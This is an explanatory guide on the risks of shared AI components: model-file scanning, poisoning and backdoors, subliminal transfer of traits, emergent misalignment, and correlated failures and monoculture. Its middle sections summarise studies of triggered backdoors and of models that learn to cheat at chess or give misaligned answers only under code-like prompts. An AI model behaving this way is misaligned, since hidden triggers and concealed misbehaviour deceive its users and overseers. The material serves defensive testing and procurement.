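Hugging Face scans Pickle files with PickleScan, which gives warnings for about 29 of every 100 harmless files. People who get that many false warnings will soon stop reading them. Qin and colleagues checked the 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in a sample of popular models and found that all of them were harmless.

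DITTO simulates loading a file without carrying out the risky steps, then uses a language model to judge whether those steps look like ordinary loading. Its developers ran the comparison, and the result depends on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small and older model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. It is also slower, taking about four seconds per file, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the others.

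None of the three older scanners could read seven malicious files with unusual packaging, so an integrator should treat "could not scan" as a failed check. A restricted loader, which refuses any instruction that isn't on an approved list, is safer but sometimes impractical. One such loader rejected 51 of 252 harmless models. Scanners and restricted loaders check only the code that rebuilds the model, so they can't find anything harmful that the model learned in training.

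### Behaviour planted in the training data

In an attack called poisoning, someone plants a fault in a model's weights by adding documents to its training data. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Much training text comes from public websites, some of which anyone can edit.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, even though the larger models learned from more clean text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data, and found that 100 were not enough.

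| Model size (weights) | Usual training text for that size (tokens) | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model here, that would take about 155,000 documents of the same length, so an attack that needs only 250 is much easier to carry out.

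Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained a model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. An integrator therefore can't count on a large clean dataset to dilute a few bad examples.

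It is less clear how long a backdoor lasts. In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text, for at least 1,700 steps, slowly weakened this backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned text. They did not test whether a backdoor survives the full safety training that a commercial model gets, and earlier studies disagree on whether it does. They also don't know whether it would take more poisoned documents to teach a model behaviour more complicated than producing gibberish or changing language.

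Ordinary tests are unlikely to find a backdoor. If one in a million letters to the benefits office contains the trigger, a test on 10,000 letters has about a 1% chance of including it. The integrator can check its own fine-tuning data more thoroughly. The benefits office's contractor used only a few hundred letters, so one person could read them all and check who supplied the labels. The contractor has to rely on the supplier to check the original training data.

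### Biases that survive fine-tuning

A bias can persist without an attacker because nothing in the new training data corrects it. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, began with a planted bias because it is easy to measure. They put a yellow square on some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and trained a model on it. They then adapted the model to other tasks, using images without squares. Adding a square to a test image still caused mistakes, though fewer when they had retrained the whole network instead of only its last layer.

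The paper explains this with a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Call the weights w and a training example xᵢ, with the label yᵢ equal to 0 or 1. Each training step changes the weights by

change in w = −η × (σ(w·xᵢ) − yᵢ) × xᵢ

where η is the step size and σ(w·xᵢ) is the model's predicted probability that the label is 1. The change is always a multiple of the example. If a feature v is absent from every example, so that v·xᵢ = 0, then the training never changes v·w, which is how strongly the model responds to that feature. Large networks are more complicated, but the same thing can happen in them. The sorter learned from bank complaints, so that training may have left whatever G had learned about words that only patients use largely as it was.

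Naturally occurring biases also carried over to adapted models. Salman and colleagues adapted models trained on ImageNet to a dataset without tennis balls. The models remained sensitive to yellow circles, which they had associated with tennis balls in ImageNet. Models trained from scratch on the new dataset did not have this bias.

Fine-tuning can remove a bias with the right data. When Salman and colleagues added yellow squares to the fine-tuning images at random, retraining the whole network removed the planted bias, but retraining only the last layer did not. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that relatively minor changes to the fine-tuning data could correct inherited biases, often with a negligible effect on performance. To choose the right data, however, the integrator has to know which bias to look for.

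*Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that the gender biases of base language models and of their versions trained to follow instructions have a correlation above 0.98, although the training reduced the biases somewhat. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) finds that models with the same original training have more similar biases in reasoning than models with the same instruction data.

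Rewording a question helps distinguish a lasting bias from one caused by the phrasing. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make 4,442 random choices, 30 times in the same words and 30 times in everyday scenarios. One model always chose the monarch when asked for a random popular butterfly, and still chose it in 93% of the scenarios. It picked 42 as a random number 73% of the time, but only 13% of the time in the scenarios. The researchers call biases that persist across scenarios deep and those that fade shallow. The deepest biases matched the original model's favourite answer 62% of the time, compared with 21% for the shallowest. Further fine-tuning reduced deep biases by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. A preference for monarchs is harmless, and social biases may respond differently, but the method is easy to copy.

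For example, the clinic could take 200 urgent messages and write each one twice, once plainly and once with an apology. Suppose the sorter flags only one version in 30 of the pairs, and in 28 of those it flags the plain one. If tone didn't matter, it would flag the plain one in about half of the 30, so this is strong evidence of a bias against apologetic messages. The clinic could then give G the same pairs and ask which messages are urgent. The answers would suggest whether the bias came from G or from the bank's data.

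### Traits passed on through generated data

Many developers train models on text that other models generated, as in distillation. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that this text can pass on traits it never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal, had it continue number sequences, and removed any output that wasn't a number sequence. A student model fine-tuned on the numbers then named that animal as its favourite more often.

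In these experiments, the student picked up the teacher's preference when both came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. If the student and teacher start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher on any subject also tends to move its weights towards the teacher's, so it can acquire the trait too.

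Later work shows that a shared base model matters a great deal but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what small models had in common. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did. The control students had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
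|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Experiments on larger models disagree about whether number sequences can carry traits between model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model generated a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. Ordinary prose seems to carry traits between families more easily than numbers do.

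The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training only a small add-on to the model. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it after full retraining, but in a much smaller model. Nief and colleagues also found that the instructions at the start of a conversation can hide the trait. One student named wolves in 98% of answers when these instructions matched the ones used in training, but in only 1% when they didn't.

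More serious traits can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. In another test, the teacher cheated at computer chess. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training. Teacher and student had the same base model in both tests. Several of the strongest results also required giving the student the teacher's probabilities for each next word, which contain more information than the text alone.

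Reading the generated data or filtering out suspicious words won't reliably catch a trait like this. An integrator should ask which model produced the data and whether that model is related to the student. If the supplier doesn't know, the integrator should use the ancestry tests described earlier. Choosing a student from a different model family than the teacher reduces the risk. If the teacher has a known fault, the integrator should test the student for it under both the instructions used in training and those used in the product.

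### When narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning can also turn a narrow fault in a dataset into a broad fault in the model. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen to show the effect, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

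Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. The models usually learned to write insecure code before they began to misbehave elsewhere. Stopping training early avoided the problem in five of the seven runs where it appeared, while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Newer models may also be more resistant. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests eight open models and finds that the two most recent are the least susceptible, and that one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, shows virtually no change. Developers can also mix safety examples into the training. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) finds that this works best overall when developers choose examples that an aligned and a misaligned model treat very differently.

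But a defence can hide the problem instead of removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When asked to answer in a format that resembled the code, however, a model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Prompts resembling code could also bring out misbehaviour in a misaligned model that had afterwards been trained on 10,000 harmless examples.

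An integrator who buys a fine-tuned model should therefore ask what the fine-tuning data looked like and test the model with prompts that resemble it. If the website chatbot's maker had fine-tuned it on advertising copy, the clinic could test it by asking for health advice in the form of an advertisement.

### Which checks to do first

Someone with little time or money should start by checking the file, because harmful code in it can do damage before any test of the model's behaviour begins. The benefits office's contractor should first confirm the model's exact name, since attackers publish models with names similar to popular ones, and record the exact version. If the software firm publishes a hash or a digital signature, the contractor should check the file against it. A match shows that the firm released that file, but not that the firm's own data and software were clean.

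The contractor should then look for a safetensors or GGUF version, because these formats prevent the weights file from running hidden instructions. Some models also come with separate program files, so the contractor should keep off any setting that lets the model's repository run its own code. If only a Pickle file is available, the contractor should scan it and open it with a restricted loader on a computer that has no network connection or confidential data. A clean scan means only that the scanner recognised no attack. The software that loads the model can also be compromised. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack in which criminals added cryptocurrency-mining code to the software for YOLO models, which scanning the model file would not have found.

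The next step is to compare the model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning. The contractor can run the same 1,000 letters through the firm's version and the tuned one, and have a caseworker read only the letters that the two label differently. This finds changes that the tuning caused, but not faults that both versions share. To find shared faults, the contractor needs correct labels from the office's staff and pairs of reworded letters. Testing a chatbot also requires questions unrelated to its job and questions in the style of its fine-tuning data. If 300 varied questions produce no bad answers, the rule of three suggests a rate below about 1% for questions of that kind. The estimate doesn't apply to other kinds of question, as the insecure-code experiments show.

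An expert with access to both sets of weights can also compare the models' internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds that differences in this activity can reveal what the fine-tuning was about. A small office could reserve this comparison for a model whose origin it has reason to doubt.

The clinic can't inspect the sorter's file because it uses the model as a service. The clinic should ask the firm which of these checks it has done, and should also run its own tests of the sorter's behaviour.

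Monitoring comes last because it can find a fault only after the model is in use, but it may be the only way to find a backdoor with an unknown trigger. The benefits office should record each letter's score and the model version, and have someone read a random sample of unflagged letters every week. If an obviously urgent letter gets a score near zero, staff should save the exact text, including any odd characters, and test whether removing parts of it changes the score. They should then send the result to the software firm, which can check whether the same fault affects the bank and the clinic.

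## Estimating how often systems with a shared component fail together

The checks so far have each covered one system at a time. The benefits office can use them to measure how many letters its sorter gets wrong, but not to find out whether other offices get letters from the same people wrong. A resident whose letter is missorted at one office may still get help from another, but may get none if every office missorts their letters.

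Suppose a city's benefits, housing and tax offices each use an AI system to sort messages, and each system misfiles messages from 10% of residents. If the systems fail on the same people, 10% of residents have trouble with all three offices, but if they fail on entirely separate people, nobody does. Each office's test of its own system would show the same 10% failure rate in both cases.

Failing together doesn't increase the total number of failures. If the sorter at each of the three offices fails for 10% of 100,000 residents, there are 30,000 failures either way. If the sorters fail independently, 27,100 residents have trouble with at least one office. If the failures coincide completely, only 10,000 residents have trouble, but they have it at all three. Coinciding failures are much worse if any one of the offices could have referred a family to emergency housing. They are better if a family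 needs all three offices to act before it gets anything, because fewer families go without.

### Measuring joint failure

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure the overlap. For k systems, where system i fails a share fᵢ of people, their ratio is

H = (share of people whom all k systems fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

The ratio divides the share of people whom all the systems fail by the share they would all fail if their failures were independent. A ratio of 1 fits independent failures, and a higher ratio means the systems tend to fail the same people. A failure can be a wrong classification or, where there is no agreed right answer, a rejection. The systems can do different jobs, provided the same people use them.

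If the three offices' errors were independent, all three would misfile messages from 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of residents, or 100 in 100,000. If an audit finds that all three misfile messages from 2% of residents, the ratio of observed to expected joint failures is 20, and 2,000 people are affected instead of 100.

The highest possible ratio rises with the systems' accuracy. It is 100 for three systems that each fail 10% of people and 10,000 for three that each fail 1%. An auditor should therefore report the share of people affected along with the ratio.

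### Who could collect the data

The auditor needs to know how each office treated each resident and whether that treatment was correct. The auditor doesn't need access to the models but must match each person's records across offices, which privacy rules may forbid. Bommasani and colleagues offer a version that compares groups instead of individuals, but it can miss most of the problem. In their experiments with census data, the ratios for racial groups were close to 1, while the ratios for individuals were clearly higher.

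Nobody holds the records of both the clinic and the benefits office. A city that gives each resident a single number for all its services could match them, as could a regulator with the power to request records. A supplier that runs all three sorters sees every message, but usually doesn't know which messages come from the same person or what happened afterwards. An easier substitute is to send the same labelled letters to every system and count the ones that all of them get wrong. This measures joint failure per letter instead of per person, but it needs no private records if staff write the letters themselves.

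The sample has to be large because joint failures are rare. If 20 out of 1,000 residents have trouble with all three offices, the true ratio is probably between 12 and 31. If 2 out of 100 do, the true ratio could be from about 2 to 70.

Bommasani and colleagues also point out that no single organisation causes joint failures, and one acting alone can't always fix them, so none has much reason to look for them. They suggest that a high ratio could justify giving auditors access to otherwise secret systems, which would help where suppliers conceal that their systems share a component.

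### Experiments with shared data and shared models

It seems obvious that sharing a component makes systems fail together more often, but Bommasani and colleagues found this only some of the time.

Researchers tested the effect of shared data by using a US census survey of 3.6 million people to train models that predicted whether someone had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. They compared training all three models on the same people with training each on different people drawn at random from the survey. They also ran a similar experiment on 1,000 German credit records. Sharing the training data generally increased joint failure, while the rate expected from the models' separate error rates alone stayed nearly the same. A buyer who compared only error rates would have missed the increase. The effect didn't appear in every comparison,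 and it faded with larger datasets, probably because large random samples from the same survey are much alike.

To test the effect of sharing a model, Bommasani and colleagues trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some started from CLIP, a general-purpose vision model, and others started from scratch. Surprisingly, the models trained from scratch had the most joint failures, although they shared no weights. The researchers suspect that these models learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training kept the models built on it from doing the same.

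The adaptation method also mattered. Models built by keeping CLIP fixed and training only a final layer failed together more often than models built by retraining all of CLIP. The same was true of models built from RoBERTa, a language model. But a method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's weights unchanged produced no more joint failure than retraining everything, so the share of weights that models have in common is a poor predictor of joint failure. An integrator should ask a supplier which model it used and how it adapted that model. These were small models doing simple tasks, and modern general-purpose models may behave differently.

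### Commercial systems that fail on the same cases

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, applied the idea to products that companies were selling. They used records of how systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others performed on eleven datasets between 2020 and 2022, with three competing systems for each task. On every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than independence predicts. These are five of the eleven, with the last two columns calculated from the published error rates:

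| Task (dataset) | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong | Expected if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in faces (EXPW) | 27.2%, 34.8%, 37.8% | 18.1% | 3.6% | 5 |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 5 |
| Tone of a text (IMDB) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3 |
| Tone of a text (SHOP) | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 3.9% | 0.09% | 43 |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% | about 260 |

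The last row has by far the highest ratio and the fewest joint failures, which is why the ratio should never appear alone.

Systems mostly improved on cases that at least one competitor already got right. On average, only 10% of a system's gains from one year to the next were on cases that both competitors got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have improved on. Amazon's system for judging the tone of a text correctly classified 303 more of the 12,000 texts in one dataset in 2021 than in 2020. It corrected 78 texts that all three systems had got wrong, but it also newly failed on 78 that both competitors got wrong, so the number of joint failures didn't change.

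Competing products may fail together because they share data or were built from the same earlier model, or because some cases are hard for everyone. Toups and colleagues used one set of face pictures in which ten people had labeled each picture. The more those people disagreed, the more often all three systems failed, but the systems also failed together on some pictures that people found easy.

The researchers then worked out how much difficulty alone could explain. In a typical fit to their data, about a quarter of cases are 3.5 times as hard as average. For the three city offices, that would mean a failure rate of 35% on the hard quarter of letters and about 1.7% on the rest. Even if the sorters had nothing in common, all three would fail on

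0.25 × 0.35³ + 0.75 × 0.017³ ≈ 1.1%

of letters, a ratio of about 11. So a ratio of 20 shows that failures coincide, but much of it might remain if every office bought an unrelated sorter. To find out how much, the city could run some unrelated sorters on the same letters and calculate their ratio too.

People also fail together. Toups and colleagues compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 pictures of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' results overlapped more than the models' did. But the models' joint failures varied with skin colour, while the dermatologists' overlap didn't vary significantly. The models' joint failures were 8.2 percentage points more common on the darkest skin than they would be if the models failed independently, and 1.5 points less common on the lightest skin.

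### Do different language models make different mistakes?

An organisation that worries about joint failure might buy from several suppliers. Whether this helps depends on how often their models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. Coming from the same company raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

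A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A buyer who chose one as a backup for the other would have gained almost nothing.

Part of the agreement may come from the questions. The ones that good models still get wrong may be those with a particularly tempting wrong answer.

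Newer studies find the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines models that judge which of two answers is better. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's own Gemini models. A standard formula converts an average correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

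n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The average correlation across all six leading judges was 0.44, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding weaker models therefore provided more independent evidence, but it didn't always make a majority vote more accurate, because the weaker models made more mistakes.

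Majority voting also did worse than the best single model in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but an organisation that has to pick one answer can't count on that accuracy because it doesn't know which model to believe.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems and found that combining them helped a little. Majority voting achieved less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, and no combination beat the best single model. Combining programs from different models worked better than combining several from one model, while changing the style of the instructions made almost no difference.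 *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a more encouraging result by Ron and colleagues, in which voting among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. The same paper warns that different company names are weak evidence that models fail independently, partly because companies train on overlapping public text.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. This figure deserves less weight because the models are old and each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for all three. Even forecasters who all stayed near 50% and otherwise guessed independently would have highly correlated errors by this measure.

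Shared mistakes also make it risky to use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrates models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company. This happens because the judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. If the clinic used G to grade a chatbot built on G, the grades would probably be too high.

### How a better shared ranking can lead to worse hiring

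The measurements above concern people whom every system fails. Organisations that use a shared system can also be worse off, even when it is more accurate than what they had before. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can lower the total quality of their decisions even without an unexpected shock.

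In their model, two firms each want to hire one person. The firms choose in a random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available on its list. A firm can make its own list or use a more accurate one from an algorithm, but the algorithm gives both firms the same list.

In a simplified example with 100 rounds of hiring, Ana and Ben are strong candidates and Carl is weak. A firm's own list puts a strong candidate first 80% of the time, and the algorithm's list does so 90% of the time. On either list, Ana and Ben are equally likely to come first, and the other two names follow in random order.

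If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses first hires a strong candidate in 90 rounds. The other firm takes the second name on the same list, which is the remaining strong candidate in 45 of those rounds. In the 10 rounds where the algorithm ranks Carl first, the other firm always gets a strong candidate. That makes 90 + 45 + 10 = 145 strong hires.

If each firm makes its own list, the firm that chooses first hires a strong candidate in only 80 rounds, but the second firm's list is now independent of the first's. In 32 of those 80 rounds, the second firm's favourite is the strong candidate who is still free. In another 32, its favourite has already been hired, and its next choice is strong half the time, which adds 16 strong hires. In the 20 rounds where the first firm hires Carl, the second firm again gets a strong candidate. Together the two firms make 80 + 32 + 16 + 20 = 148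 strong hires.

The firms would still both choose the algorithm. These are the chances that a firm hires a strong candidate, averaged over choosing first and second:

| | Other firm makes its own list | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm makes its own list | 74% | 72% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 82% | 72.5% |

Whatever the other firm does, the algorithm is the better choice, so both firms end up at 72.5% when they could have had 74%.

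Kleinberg and Raghavan's general result is that, however accurate the firms' own lists are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt and that lowers the total quality of their hires. The result holds under two conditions. First, when two independent lists disagree about who is best, a list's first name must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when its competitor used a less accurate list.

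The proof uses the level of accuracy at which a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm's list or its own. If the algorithm is only as accurate as the firm's own list, the firm prefers its own, because the top choice from an independent list is worth more than the second choice from a shared one. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At the point in between where the firm is indifferent, it would do better with its own list if the competitor also gave up the algorithm, because the competitor would then be less likely to take the best candidate. Both firms would therefore gain if they both stopped using the algorithm. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers it, even though using it still lowers the firms' combined result.

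The theorem proves only that such an algorithm exists, so other shared algorithms may do no harm. In the example, the harm occurs only if the algorithm's accuracy is between about 89% and 96%. Below that range, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm would keep its own list, and above it, the shared list gives better results overall. The loss is also small, at 3 strong hires out of 148. The model's "welfare" counts only the quality of the people hired, not what happens to applicants.

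### The case for a single algorithm

Five years later, Raghavan co-wrote a partial defence of monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that most objections to monoculture are weaker than they look.

Hedden and Raghavan dispute the best-known objection to a shared hiring algorithm, that it shuts some people out of every job. They argue that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how firms choose. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one candidate is left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Someone one firm rejects may also get the next job, because the people ranked above them have already been hired. A shared algorithm changes who is left out, and a biased one could leave out a whole group, but several different algorithms can together do the same.

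Kim and colleagues' simulations of hiring suggest that sharing a model can leave more applicants without any interview but help those who find work get a job they want. The researchers had 20 language models rate real CVs, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would have got none. If all the firms had used one model for the same job, 75% would have got none. The researchers also simulated job offers, with one place at each firm. Applicants who found work were most likely to get a job they wanted when all the firms shared a model, because the same people received many offers and could choose. The firms did worst in this case, since the strongest applicants were less likely to be hired.

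So the reply works for jobs only because the number of places is fixed. The city's offices have no fixed limit on how many urgent messages they may answer, so if the sorters fail the same 2,000 residents, no other resident gains a place. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the argument changes when one person's success doesn't use up an opportunity. Their example is film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor. They leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

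Their paper also considers whether a shared algorithm gives people too little control over their prospects, or makes it too easy to game the system. They find that a shared algorithm could be better or worse than several different ones in these respects. Applicants facing a single algorithm know what to aim for, but tricks that work once work everywhere. Using many algorithms gives more chances to people who can afford to send more applications.

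Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result depends on this loss, since two lists contain more information than one. Hedden and Raghavan answer that someone could combine the separate algorithms into one and give it to every firm. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates chose the best people, separate algorithms did almost as well, and a shared algorithm no better than any one firm's did worst.

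The simulations assume that the firms' errors are independent, but language models' errors are correlated, and in the tests on law and code, a vote did worse than the best single model. Those tests suggest that pooling would help less in practice than in the simulations, though they don't refute the idea, because averaging numerical estimates can work better than counting votes. Hedden and Raghavan point out that correlated errors also weaken the case for separate algorithms, because algorithms that make the same mistakes add little information. They admit that it may not be practical to collect every firm's data and judgement in one place.

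The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling concerns learning over time. Suppose everyone picks whichever option has done best so far. If everyone shares the same records and the better of two options has an unlucky start, nobody may ever try it again. If several groups keep separate records, at least one is likely to stay with the better option. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to discover which option is better. Large online platforms partly avoid the problem by deliberately trying uncertain options. A sorter that learns only from the messages it flags has a similar weakness, because it gets no data on the urgent ones it missed.

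### Getting different models out of one dataset

Organisations that can't obtain separate data might still be able to train models that make different mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when a single dataset can be used to train k models that are each accurate and rarely all fail on the same case.

A model can fail on a case because the dataset lacks the relevant examples, or because of an unlucky random choice during training, such as the order of the training examples. Retraining on the same data with new random choices can help with bad luck, but not with missing examples.

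For bad luck, they use a property called replicability. A training method is replicable at a given case if, with its random choices held fixed, it nearly always gives the same answer when trained on a different sample from the same population. This sounds like the opposite of variety. But if the answer hardly depends on the sample, any errors must come mostly from the random choices, so new random choices give the next model a fresh chance. Let q be the probability that a single model fails on the case, and let ρ be the probability that a new sample changes the answer. If q is below one half, then with probability at least 1 − √ρ over the choice of sample,

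probability that all k models fail ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 5% and ρ = 1%, the limit is 20% for one model, 0.8% for three and 0.03% for five. The limit is cautious, but it falls quickly as k grows.

Missing examples are harder to deal with. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 belongs to a group that needs different treatment. A random dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group, in which case every model trained on it may fail that group. The chance falls to 5% with 3,000 people and 0.7% with 5,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data. Even if the software firm trained a hundred sorters on the bank's complaints, none would learn from those complaints how a worried patient writes.

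When there is plenty of data, they recommend the simpler method of splitting it and training each model on a different part. If each model fails on a case with probability q, then k models trained on separate parts all fail on it with probability qᵏ. Each part must be large enough to train a good model. Replicable training usually needs much more data than this, so it makes sense mainly for organisations that want replicability for other reasons.

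A shared general-purpose model can undo some of the benefit. Suppose products built on half of the possible starting models never fail on a certain kind of case, and products built on the other half fail 20% of the time, so the average failure rate is 10%. Three products with independently chosen starting models would all fail together 0.1% of the time. If they share one starting model, they would all fail together 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.4% of the time, even if each firm fine-tunes its product separately. This is theoretical work on yes-or-no decisions, and the paper doesn't test it on large language models.

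### One good component or several different ones

The choice depends on what people lose when a system fails them. Suppose again that each of the city's sorters fails 10% of residents. The offices could keep three sorters with independent errors, all adopt one of them, or all use a majority vote of the three:

| Arrangement | Residents with trouble at one or more offices | Residents with trouble at all three |
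|---|---|---|
| Three independent sorters | 27,100 | 100 |
| One sorter for all | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One shared vote of the three | 2,800 | 2,800 |

Having the sorters vote exposes the fewest residents to any error, while using separate sorters leaves the fewest residents failed by every system. Both advantages shrink if the sorters' errors overlap, as they do in real systems.

A single component is better when it is clearly more accurate than the alternatives. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, firms made the best hires with the newest models, although these models made more similar errors than randomly chosen models did. A single component also makes sense when the number of places is fixed, or when an organisation can properly test only one. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when one algorithm makes every decision.

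Using several components is worthwhile when one success is enough, a missed case does lasting harm, and the components make different mistakes. According to *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), choosing the most accurate models would always be best if their errors were independent. Because they aren't, a more varied set can sometimes do better. In the paper's example, a set of models averaging 72% accuracy reaches the right answer together, while a set averaging 81% fails because nearly all its members make the same error. A second supplier also helps if the first one's service goes down, even if both models make identical mistakes.

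The clinic can measure the benefit before it pays for a second sorter. Suppose it runs both sorters on 300 old messages known to be urgent, and the current sorter misses 30 while the new one misses 36. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 30 × 36 / 300 = 3.6 of the same messages, so the new sorter would catch about 26 of the 30 that the clinic now misses. If they instead miss 18 of the same messages, the new sorter catches only 12 of the 30. The nurses will also have more false alarms to read if the clinic flags every message that either sorter flags.

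A nurse who reads every message before closing time could catch the other 18. But people can miss the same cases as software, so the clinic should mix those 18 messages with some ordinary ones and ask a nurse who hasn't seen them which are urgent.

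## Updating, replacing or withdrawing a component that many systems use

The clinic's test results, including its comparison of two sorters, are for particular versions of those sorters. If a supplier changes a version or stops offering it, the results may no longer apply. Some updates fix dangerous faults, so the clinic can't avoid this problem by refusing every update. It needs a way to decide which updates to accept, and a plan for losing a component altogether.

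### How a better component can make a product worse

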